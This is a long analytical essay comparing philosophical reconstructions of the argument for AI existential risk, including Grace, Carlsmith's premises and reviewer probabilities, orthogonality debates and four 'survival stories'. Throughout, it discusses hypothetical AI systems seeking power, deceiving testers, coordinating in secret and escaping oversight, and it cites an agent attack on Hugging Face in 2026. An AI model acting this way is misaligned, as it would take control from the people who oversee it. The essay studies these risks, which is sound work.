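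Jenner and Treutlein reply that the argument doesn't require most tasks to have headroom. It requires only that some valuable tasks have plenty, so that companies build very powerful systems, and that AI can become better at seizing the world than people are at defending it. They guessed that most of their readers would agree and didn't argue the point further. They were probably right about readers on a forum for alignment researchers, but a skeptic would want to see the argument. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers are among the most worried about AI, offered ribosomes as evidence that thinking can lead to extraordinary powers. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells, do show that far better technology than ours is physically possible. But evolution found them by trial and error over an immense time, so they don't show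 how quickly thought alone could produce such technology.

### Whether the smarter side wins, and whether it would try

Grace sees little sign, in nature or in society, that the more intelligent party ends up in control. Elephants are smarter than gnats but don't rule them. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of control over the world. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and AI systems may be short of all of them.

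Grace uses chess ratings to answer the objection that humans are too alike in intelligence for these comparisons to show much. The best and worst players differ by about 2,000 points, while an amateur beats random play by between 400 and 2,800, so the range among humans is large compared with the gap between amateurs and random play. A reader replied that chess ratings depend heavily on practice and so can't measure the range of general intelligence. The reply is sound, and it leaves Grace's income figures open to the original objection. Her elephant example is better evidence, but only about animals that can't make plans together or invent weapons.

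She also doubts that most goals would give an AI reason to attempt a takeover. She gives the example of her own wish for good romance. Controlling the universe would probably help a little, but it would be so difficult and take so many resources that it never makes sense as a step toward a date. AI systems might find takeover easier than she would, but they would attempt it only if it were enough easier to go from laughably unhelpful to the best plan available.

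If a successful takeover is worth 1 to an AI, a failed one is worth 0, and working within the rules is worth w, then an attempt with probability p of success is worth making only if p is greater than w. An AI that can get 90% of what it wants by selling things on Amazon would need more than a 90% chance of defeating humanity to justify an attempt. An AI that wants to convert the whole galaxy into something can get almost none of that legally, so even a poor chance may be enough.

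According to the *Cruxes* post, Grace's reassurance requires that no powerful AI wants long-run influence over the universe, since one could be enough. This assumes that one ambitious system could defeat everyone else, including the AI systems that are doing well under the existing order. Those systems would lose if it succeeded, so they would have reason to help stop it, unless they decided to join it. The AI systems in such a fight would need to coordinate in secret, and the attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI agents in the summer of 2026 suggests that people shouldn't count on them failing to coordinate.

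### How much AI labor, and how fast it grows

Even hostile systems need enough thinking time to carry out a takeover. Grace writes that AI systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't do it, while systems as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. Only some AI labor will come from goal-directed systems, only some of that will serve the systems' own goals, and only some of that will go toward seizing power.

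If AI does 5% of the world's cognitive work, goal-directed systems do 30% of the AI's part, a tenth of their work serves their own goals, and a tenth of that goes into plans for takeover, then those plans get 0.015% of the world's cognitive work. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the shares all staying small at the same time. Thousands of copies of one model have the same training and may have the same hidden goal. If they do, the share of their work serving that goal could jump from almost nothing to nearly everything when circumstances change.

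The amount of AI labor could also grow very quickly if AI systems improve AI. Grace accepts that there may be such a feedback loop, but a loop can run at any speed. Technology has been helping to improve technology for centuries. A simple equation makes her point more exact. Let C be the capability of AI systems, and suppose it grows at the rate

dC/dt = k·Cʳ,

where k sets the overall pace and r says how strongly capability speeds up its own growth. Any r above zero gives a feedback loop. If r is ½, capability grows roughly with the square of time, which is faster every year in absolute terms but slower in percentage terms. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is 2, capability goes to infinity at a definite date, which an economist would call a singularity and an engineer would call a sign that the model has stopped applying. But that date is 1/(k·C₀), where C₀ is the starting capability,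 so with a small enough k even the explosive version could take a century.

The *Cruxes* post claimed that models of this loop lead either to stagnation or to explosion, and never to slightly faster business as usual. In percentage terms that is nearly right, because steady growth requires r to be exactly 1, but the explosion need not come soon. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that whoever has AI systems able to do research will set them to improving themselves, because the advantage over competitors is too great to give up. That incentive makes the loop very likely to exist, which Grace had already granted, but it is little evidence about k or r.

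Amdahl's law is also a reason not to judge the loop's speed by how much of the research AI does. If AI did four fifths of the work instantly and the rest took as long as ever, research would go five times faster. The remaining fifth might be large experiments that need weeks on scarce chips. Estimating the loop's speed requires knowing whether each generation of models arrives sooner than the previous one did, or brings a larger improvement.

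A second argument for rapid growth is that humans and chimpanzees have fairly similar brains but very different achievements, so a small step past the human level might bring another enormous change. Grace suspects that some of the relevant difference lies in communication, as in the example of Alice and Bob. If humans owe their success to their ability to pool knowledge, AI systems trained on that knowledge already have this advantage and can't gain it again.

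Her ninth gap is that words such as "control", "power" and "aligned" are vague, and that the danger might disappear once people think more clearly. She draws a comparison with the "population bomb", a compelling abstract argument for a mass famine that didn't happen. She guesses that the vagueness can be fixed without weakening the case for worry. The *Cruxes* post defends the abstractions in the famine argument, since either population growth had to slow, food production had to rise, or people would starve. The forecasters went wrong by ruling out the first two. Grace could make a similar criticism of people who are certain of catastrophe from AI.

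### The same argument about corporations

In the fourth part, Grace reprints the basic case with "corporation" substituted for "superhuman AI system". In this version, corporations are goal-directed because goal-directed behavior is profitable, and nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals humanity would want. They can do things no individual can, and they accumulate power, so they will probably take the future from humans and make it about as bad as an empty universe. Few people believe this conclusion, although many think corporations cause serious problems. Grace reasons that if the argument fails for corporations, it needs something more before anyone should accept it for AI.

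She says herself that corporations might differ from AI systems because they consist of humans who can rein them in, and because they may not be smart or coherent enough to be deadly. Jenner and Treutlein rely mostly on scale. Each corporation contains a small fraction of humanity, its members only partly share its aims, and coordinating them is hard. They argue that corporations therefore have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity, whereas AI systems might. Soares made the same point on Twitter, writing that humans "can't stack into superintelligent corps".

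These replies rescue the conclusion, but each needs a premise that the basic case leaves out. If AI systems differ from companies in scale, the case has to state that AI capability will go far beyond what large organizations of people can do, which makes headroom and speed central. If they differ in coherence, AI systems must be more single-minded than a company, and Grace questioned that claim when she described useful systems that fall well short of maximizing anything. Jenner and Treutlein's version states the premise about scale, so Grace's objection defeats the short version of the argument but not theirs.

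The most important difference between corporations and AI systems may be that corporations are made up of people. A company that decided to poison the atmosphere would need the cooperation of thousands of employees who breathe the same air. AI systems don't need air to breathe. But as long as they depend on people to run power stations and make chips, those people can refuse to cooperate, just as a company's employees can. This protection weakens as machines take over those jobs. It also weakens for corporations as AI replaces employees who might object.

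One reader accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. The reader argued that corporations are building AI faster than anyone else, so someone who warned 500 years ago that misaligned corporations would eventually destroy life on Earth might turn out to have been right. That would make corporations part of the cause of an AI catastrophe, but it gives no independent reason to expect one.

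### How likely the gaps leave catastrophe

Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, because enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly. But she doesn't see how anyone would come to think catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

Many of the gaps on Grace's list could each prevent disaster on their own. If each of her sixteen objections had only a 10% chance of being enough to prevent it, and those chances were independent, the probability that none would be enough is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. Somebody could therefore find every objection weak and still put the risk well below even odds. However, the chances are related. A very fast feedback loop would remove the time that several of the other gaps rely on, so somebody who believes in such a loop can reject half the list with one argument.

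A reader suggested reversing the exercise by taking each of Grace's pictures of a world where AI goes well, asking what would have to happen to reach it and keep it, and listing the obstacles. The resulting list might persuade someone that catastrophe *is* overwhelmingly likely, and the reader put the probability at 80%. Grace treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs explaining, whereas the reader treats lasting safety that way. A long list of requirements can make either outcome look unlikely, so its length can't settle which one is the default.

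### Ten arguments for worry

Two years later, Grace and Young (2024) did the reverse in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* and collected reasons to worry. Each argument comes with a summary, usually in two to four numbered steps, one or more counterarguments, and a picture. They also attached polls asking readers how they felt about the arguments.

| Argument | Main claim | One listed counterargument |
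|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable systems with bad goals gain control of the future | Corporations seem to fit the argument too |
| Second species | Superior abilities made humans dominant, so superior AI will dominate humans | Elephants don't clearly dominate beetles |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People hand most decisions to AI because it decides better | People already use far superior software without losing power |
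| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | AI may speed up human participation as well |
| Human non-alignment | AI lets some people create futures that others find catastrophic | The same is true of anything that empowers people |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up other dangerous technologies and spreads access to them | Developing a technology needn't make its use likely |
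| Powerful black boxes | Developers don't understand the systems they train | People have long used biological products they don't fully understand |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that harms everyone | AI's effect on competition is unclear |
| Large impacts | Very large changes bring a higher chance of very large harms | Electricity has large impacts too |
| Expert opinion | Median experts often give 0.4% to 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment | Most of these groups have no proven skill at forecasting |

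The first row is the basic case from 2022, and the list gives three of Grace's objections to it: AI goals may not be bad, competence may not beat every other kind of power, and the argument applies to corporations. Her points about shared culture and about elephants reappear under the second species argument, and her doubt that change will be very rapid reappears under the argument from speed. The third row covers a danger that the earlier essay barely touched, which is that people might give power away to AI systems, much as a child king leaves decisions to advisers who understand them better. Much of the essay's third part is about whether AI systems could take power from people who want to keep it. AI systems' lack of money, allies and legal rights doesn't protect against people giving power away, because users would supply all three.

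The list also attributes its arguments more carefully than the 2022 essay did. For eight of the ten, Grace and Young name people who have discussed the argument favorably, including Yudkowsky, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. For each attribution, Young estimated an 80% chance that the person endorsed the argument when quoted. If he was well calibrated, about four of the twenty attributions are wrong. Grace and Young warn that the people they name may consider another argument stronger or more complete. They also warn that several of the ten describe the same route to the same disaster, so the arguments shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

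### Whether skeptics took the 2022 essay as their own

Robin Hanson, an economist who has argued for years against the usual case for AI doom, recommended Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022). On 20 December 2022 he posted that he "also" recommended it, according to Upcarta, a site that collects recommendations. This shows that a skeptic approved of the essay and thought it worth reading, but he didn't say that it made his own case, or made it as strongly as he would.

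The essay's page on AI Impacts also lists a link from the article "Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve". That article's title casts doubt on a premise Grace granted for the sake of argument, that superhuman systems may arrive at all. A skeptic who doubts that premise could use her essay as a fallback argument, but would not find their main reason in it.

Most of the recorded praise came from people who were already worried. The commenter who promoted the essay to LessWrong's curated selection called it very valuable for thinking through the risk, but disagreed with most of its arguments. Such readers are the wrong audience for testing whether skeptics would accept the wording, for the reason discussed under Caplan's ideological Turing test. Their praise is better evidence about understanding, because they say the essay made them examine their own assumptions.

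Hanson also appears in the 2024 list, on the other side. Citing his 2001 writing, Grace and Young name him as the one person who has favorably discussed the argument from multi-agent dynamics. He could believe that competition may leave everyone worse off and still doubt that a misaligned superhuman system will seize the world, so calling him only a skeptic would hide a concern he may share with the people he argues against.

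## Philosophers' reconstructions of the argument for AI risk

Philosophers often check an argument by rewriting it as numbered premises that together imply the conclusion. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must then reject a premise or show that the premises don't support it. Grace looked for gaps in a loose three-step case, whereas a tighter version lets critics say exactly which premise they doubt and how unlikely they find it. It also makes misdescriptions easier to spot, because people who hold the view can point out premises they never relied on.

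### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote the version that Grace called more elaborate than her own. He was an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, and he shared the worry he was analyzing. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they plan with a model of the world that represents fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

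The six premises describe what will be true by 2070, and each assumes the ones before it:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say over a trillion dollars in total.
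5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith left out several claims that other versions rely on. His argument doesn't require AI systems to maximize utility, so the doubts Grace later raised about maximizers do little to weaken it. It also doesn't require a single system to dominate the world, or AI systems to improve themselves in a runaway cycle. The third premise is also more modest than it looks, because it only compares how hard it is to build a safe system and an unsafe one that passes its tests. It could be true even if building the safe system were fairly easy, as long as building the unsafe one were much easier.

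He gave the premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Since each is conditional on the earlier ones, he could multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

His original estimate was about 5%. In May 2022 he raised it to over 10% without changing the numbers for the premises. He had warned readers to hold all these figures lightly. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also regarded the product of the premises' probabilities as a lower bound, since AI systems could seize power without all six premises being true.

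Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% because a system has to behave well only in the situations it meets. He thought that training against visible power-seeking might do much to achieve this. He also expected ordinary tests to expose many faults before release, unless the system was deceiving its testers. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra fit this expectation by exposing faults before release, though testers can't know how many they missed. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas. That much damage falls far short of ending human control, and people would respond with recalls, laws and perhaps international agreements.

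One later critic misread Carlsmith's argument despite its numbered premises, complaining that he had given only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Carlsmith doubted whether planning combined with strategic awareness would be useful enough, since companies might do the same work with collections of specialized systems. Companies now sell agents that plan and use software tools, so his 20% doubt looks too large today, at least about planning.

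### How reviewers filled in the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review a draft of Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews, some with his replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The answers of one reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, multiplied to 0.00002%, about one in five million. Another reviewer, Nate Soares, put the overall probability above 77%. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later gave nearly the same survey to 21 superforecasters, generalist forecasters with top records on short-range questions.

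| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Christian Tarsney | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 55% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4. Power-seeking does great damage | 65% | 25% | 40% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power permanently | 40% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% |
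| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 80% | 98% |
| All six | 5% | 1% | 3.5% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, against his 21%. They expected unsafe systems to be tempting to build but thought the world would cope with them. Thorstad mostly disagreed at an earlier step, the third premise. According to the summary of his review, he wanted clearer definitions of planning and strategic awareness and a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. A writer who is concerned about AI risk and wants to steelman low estimates would need at least two texts, because an argument that institutions will contain dangerous AI doesn't express Thorstad's main doubt.

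The gap on the sixth premise may reflect different values rather than different predictions about the future. Tarsney, also a philosopher, thought it plausible that in some of these scenarios people should have handed power to the AI systems anyway. If so, whether it would be a catastrophe for the systems to take power depends partly on what one values. Carlsmith allowed that sharing power with AI might eventually be right, but he wanted people to choose it knowingly instead of having it forced on them.

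Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, compared the APS systems to China, which he described as a misaligned agent with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He was worried about China but thought that competition and correction generally restrain such agents. His comparison, like the one with corporations in Grace's essay, works best while AI systems remain about as powerful as their rivals.

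The exchange with the superforecasters barely changed Carlsmith's view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to defer to forecasters on questions so unlike those that had earned them their reputation. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did.

### The objection to multiplying stages

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares called the report clear, extensive and well-reasoned. He agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought this number much too low. Among other things, he objected to breaking a catastrophe into stages and multiplying their probabilities. Yudkowsky had earlier called the mistake he saw in such estimates the "multiple stage fallacy".

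Multiplying the probabilities of the premises is sound as long as each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Mistakes happen when people choose the numbers. They may avoid very high probabilities, and each lower number reduces the product. Someone who gives each of six premises 90% ends up at 53%, and someone who gives each 80% ends up at 26%.

People may also estimate each premise without imagining that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, premises 3, 4 and 5 each have a 90% chance of being true, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. A forecaster who considers any one of them alone should say 50%, and multiplying three such estimates gives 12.5%. But the chance that all three are true is 36.5%, because premise 3 being true is strong evidence that alignment is hard, which makes the other two much more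 likely.

Soares also thinks the risk is better described as disjunctive, meaning there are many ways to fail and any one is enough. The reader who suggested reversing Grace's exercise had a similar idea. If forecasters multiply the chances of everything that has to go right, their reluctance to give extreme numbers pushes the estimate of catastrophe up. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, complained that the report framed the problem more as avoiding a catastrophe than as reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that this might bias everyone's estimates downward.

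Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He listed the possible biases and tried a version with only three premises, which also came to about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also pointed out that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. To refute his estimate, a critic therefore has to say which of the conditional probabilities is too low and why, rather than only name the fallacy. A reader made a similar complaint about Soares's later essay on why ruin is disjunctive, saying that it stated many of Soares's beliefs but gave few mechanisms.

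The superforecasters' survey included a question that described the multi-stage problem, and their other answers offer a weak test of that problem. Good Judgment also asked them how likely out-of-control AGI (artificial general intelligence) was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070. They gave 6%, compared with 1% for Carlsmith's six premises. The later date and the assumption could explain much of that difference, so it doesn't show that the stages lowered their estimate.

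When probabilities are multiplied, the total cannot exceed the lowest one. Thorstad gave the third premise 0.1%, so his total could not be higher than that, whatever he gave the other five. Commenting on *Reviews of “Is power seeking AI an existential risk?”*, one reader said they guffawed at his total. Another defended extreme probabilities in principle but suggested more hesitation about very low ones than very high ones when they will be multiplied.

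### Two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reconstructed the argument in order to show that it fails. Their paper, which appeared online in the journal *Ratio* in 2021, uses only two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI may well arrive, and people couldn't control it.
2. An agent of any level of intelligence could have any goal.

In Müller and Cannon's reconstruction, these premises lead to the conclusion that superintelligent AI is an existential risk. They object that the meaning of "intelligence" changes between the premises. The first premise is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. The second is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching whatever goals one happens to have. Instrumental intelligence is enough for the standard example, in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole world into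 paperclips, including the people. But a system that greatly exceeded people in every mental ability would also exceed them at ethics, and Müller and Cannon think it would notice that its goal was bad.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology who has written several works warning about AI, replied within the year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepts that Müller and Cannon's two premises capture an important part of how many researchers think about the risk. Writers concerned about AI rarely endorse the wording of critics who think the argument is wrong.

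Müller and Cannon had offered defenders of the argument four options. A superintelligent agent might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able but unwilling to, or it might reflect on them but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the revision. Häggström rejected the first because it contradicts the definition of superintelligence, and the last because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. He thought such a system would sometimes reflect on its goals but rarely revise them, because it could judge a new goal only by its current one. The paperclip maker would therefore switch goals only if it expected the switch to lead to more paperclips, which it usually would not.

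Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip maker would agree because doing so would lead to more paperclips. Because of such cases, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions of the thesis. In the strong version, nearly any goal is compatible with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, while in the weak version each such pair is compatible in at least one environment.

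The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent system couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, producing paperclips had never been its final goal. He later conceded that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that such stable final goals are possible, which is part of what he was defending.

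Häggström thinks Müller and Cannon's best hope is a combination of three disputed philosophical claims: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He is skeptical but gives the combination some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. And objective morality might not favor human survival. If only pleasure matters, a perfectly moral AI might replace people with something that experiences more of it.

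Häggström also thought Müller and Cannon had misdescribed the people who make the argument. They suggested that people who reject objective moral truth can't discuss whether one ethical position is better than another. Häggström, who has such discussions almost daily, called this a "pretty bad straw man". Müller and Cannon also claimed that nobody who warns about AI is sad about human extinction while believing it might be ethically best. Häggström pointed to a passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that comes close to expressing both.

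Carlsmith's version largely avoids the ambiguity. An APS system only has to beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, and it could do that while being poor at ethics. Even a system that excelled at ethics would need a reason to care about being ethical. Carlsmith observes that an AI built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it gets smarter, even if it learns what people mean by "good". Müller and Cannon's objection is therefore stronger against the short argument they wrote down than against his.

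### Runaway self-improvement

Grace granted that AI systems may speed up their own improvement but doubted that this feedback loop has to be fast. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) examines the claim that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that the claim's leading philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Bostrom, rely on assumptions about growth that they haven't supported.

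A small calculation shows why these assumptions matter. Suppose the first round of self-improvement makes a system 10% more capable. If every later round also adds 10%, the system is a thousand times more capable after 73 rounds. If each round adds only half the percentage of the one before, its total improvement stays below 22%. AI improves AI in both cases, so a defender of the hypothesis needs evidence that the gains don't shrink.

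Thorstad softened his criticism of the growth assumptions. In the 2022 working paper, also titled *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he called them "scientifically implausible", and in the published version he called them "undersupported". The later criticism is easier to defend, but because an undersupported claim can still be true, a reader worried about AI risk can also more easily accept it without changing their mind.

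Carlsmith's argument wouldn't have to change, because he doesn't treat rapid self-improvement as essential. The best reply to Thorstad doesn't rely on it either. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that millions of AI systems no smarter than people could be dangerous enough if they ran large parts of the economy and the weapons. They borrow the word "supernumerosity" for this from a 2024 survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini in *Philosophy Compass*.

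Their reply on self-improvement itself is weaker. They cite Thorstad's doubt that "more intelligent" refers to a single measurable thing, and answer with Bostrom's idea of a mind that thinks human thoughts a trillion times faster. They then say that each improvement will speed up the next and that this could produce exponential growth, but this is the assumption for which Thorstad wanted evidence.

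Thorstad has also criticized the mathematical support for instrumental convergence. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he raises five challenges to theorems such as those of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares and of Alexander Turner and colleagues. Citing Carlsmith among others, he summarizes the argument from power-seeking as the claim that agents with many different goals will be motivated to seek power, "thereby" disempowering humanity and causing a catastrophe. This summary is accurate, but Carlsmith used several premises to get from the motivation to seek power to the disempowerment of humanity. He also thought it more likely than not that humanity would keep its power even after a trillion dollars of damage.

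### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues begin with an even shorter argument than Müller and Cannon's. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive AI must think that one of these premises is false, and the three philosophers describe four main ways in which that could happen:

- **Technical plateau:** the science is too hard, so nobody ever builds such systems.
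- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy people.
- **Oversight:** some systems do want to destroy people, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Some philosophers want to shift the burden of proof onto skeptics. A skeptic can easily dismiss an account of how AI would destroy humanity as speculative, but accounts of how humanity would survive may be speculative too, and skeptics seldom have to give one.

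A lasting ban requires governments to agree that AI is extremely dangerous and then to trust their rivals to stop. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are a promising way to bring this about, provided that people clearly blame the AI and can't dismiss the accident as something a small change would fix. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 meets the first condition better than the second. Cappelen and colleagues also conclude that safety work that prevents medium-sized accidents may make a ban less likely.

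Alignment, in their sense, is a weaker requirement than the word suggests. A system that cared only about obscure mathematics would be safe enough if it could pursue that interest without competing with people for energy and computers. But a system that left people alone and did no useful work wouldn't satisfy AI companies, which would then build another.

Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, so oversight has to work for a very long time. With a constant 0.1% risk of destruction each year, humanity would have only a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years. A 90% chance would require a yearly risk of about 1 in 28,500. If the risk instead started at 0.1% a year and halved every century, the chance of surviving indefinitely would be about 82%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would fall so smoothly, since new abilities will sometimes appear before anyone knows how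 to control them.

To estimate the chance of destruction, they multiply the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of succeeding, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 10% each it is about 66%, and at 90% each it is 0.01%. They think that 90% is unreasonably confident and that the risk is at least 5%. For someone who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance, they report a risk between 24% and 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%.

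"AI Survival Stories" starts from survival, but it still calculates the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances of several failures, as Carlsmith did. Soares's worry about stages applies here too, and a skeptic could lower the result by adding a fifth way to survive. The paper's 5% also differs from Carlsmith's because it covers thousands of years, while his estimate ran only to 2070. And the paper doesn't count it as destruction if AI systems rule but leave people free in their personal lives, an outcome Carlsmith would probably call a catastrophe if nobody had chosen it.

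Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, welcomed the approach in a reply but thought it left out part of the danger. She used a distinction from Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) between decisive risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, and accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. Her example of the second kind is a financial crisis, which no single bank causes on purpose. The system may look healthy until it is too fragile to absorb a shock. A technical plateau wouldn't remove that danger, because AI systems that never become extremely powerful could still spread through fragile institutions. An accident might also come too late to serve as a warning. She recommends something like the stress tests that central banks use.

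Vredenburgh wanted to add dangers, so her approval doesn't show whether skeptics would find their own views in the four stories. Someone who distrusts all long-range forecasts would probably refuse to pick one, for the same reason they won't accept a story of doom. Someone who expects companies, courts and regulators to manage AI as they manage other risky technologies would come closest to the oversight story, but may never have claimed that anyone could keep hostile superhuman systems under near-perfect control for thousands of years. The four stories follow from the ways the argument for risk can fail, whereas *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) starts from arguments people already make against it.

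## The skeptics' case as written by people worried about AI

Torben Swoboda, Risto Uuk and five co-authors wrote *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* to correct what they saw as an imbalance. Philosophers have defended the worry about AI in books and journals, while most critics make their case in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. The seven researchers rewrote three popular criticisms as formal arguments and assessed each one.

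It isn't obvious that all seven are worried about AI. Six hold posts only at universities, a business school or Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The seventh, Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The paper gives no probability of catastrophe. It concludes only that the three criticisms are not compelling reasons to give existential risk a lower priority, and someone who thinks the risk is fairly small could agree.

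### Three arguments from the press

The Distraction Argument has two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on AI that doesn't exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

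Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the argument that worrying about existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the funding and the worry. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They concede that some distraction is possible, since work on present harms, such as removing bias from training data, may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

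Someone could accept this whole argument and still expect AI to kill everyone, because neither premise concerns how likely that is. Garrison Lovely, a journalist, writes in *The Obsolete Newsletter* that people in the AI ethics camp also often argue that warnings about existential risk overhype what the systems can do. The formal version treats hype only as an effect of the warnings. It leaves out the charge that the warnings exaggerate AI's abilities, which is the part of the complaint that would lower the probability of catastrophe.

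The Argument from Human Frailty is about the ignorance, carelessness and selfishness of the people who design, use and regulate AI:

1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have other good reasons to do that anyway.
4. If they can reduce the risk this way and have other reasons to, there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

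Swoboda and colleagues agree that tackling familiar human failings would reduce many serious risks, but they think the fourth premise lacks support, since finding out which failings matter may require studying the takeover scenarios. If several research groups each do careful work and the combination turns out to be dangerous, nobody was frail in the ordinary sense, so the first premise is false. Defining "frailty" to cover every way technology can go wrong would keep the premise true but make it trivial.

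Perhaps few critics hold this argument as written. In the remarks the paper cites, people mostly say that misuse and misplaced trust are more urgent than a rogue superintelligence. They could believe this and still want some research on takeover. One of the cited sources on misuse is an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to warn about AI, so the remarks come partly from people who are themselves worried about it.

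The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument grants that superintelligence may arrive with goals that conflict with human values:

1. A superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints before it could threaten humanity.
2. These include the decision to build it, the surrender of the resources it needs, full automation of the economy, access to weapons of mass destruction, and the chance to shut it down.
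3. People can intervene at any of them.

The conclusion is that people can prevent a catastrophe. The psychologist Steven Pinker put it briefly in a book: "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one."

Swoboda and colleagues have little faith in checkpoints after a superintelligence exists, because it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons and leave copies of itself on many networks. They think stopping before then is more promising, but people would have to recognize the danger in time and cooperate, and no leading AI company joined the pause requested in the 2023 letter.

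Blake Richards and three co-authors gave a fuller version in a 2023 magazine essay, arguing that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy and computer chips. On this point the critics' case survives the rebuttal, because a system that made a fortune by trading would still be buying chips from factories that people run. The dependence ends only when machines run the whole supply chain, which was one of the checkpoints Richards and his co-authors had named.

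The formal conclusion, that humanity can prevent a catastrophe, is also weaker than a skeptic needs. Most people worried about AI agree with it, and many of them campaign for prevention. Skeptics who think a catastrophe is unlikely have to believe that humanity probably will prevent it.

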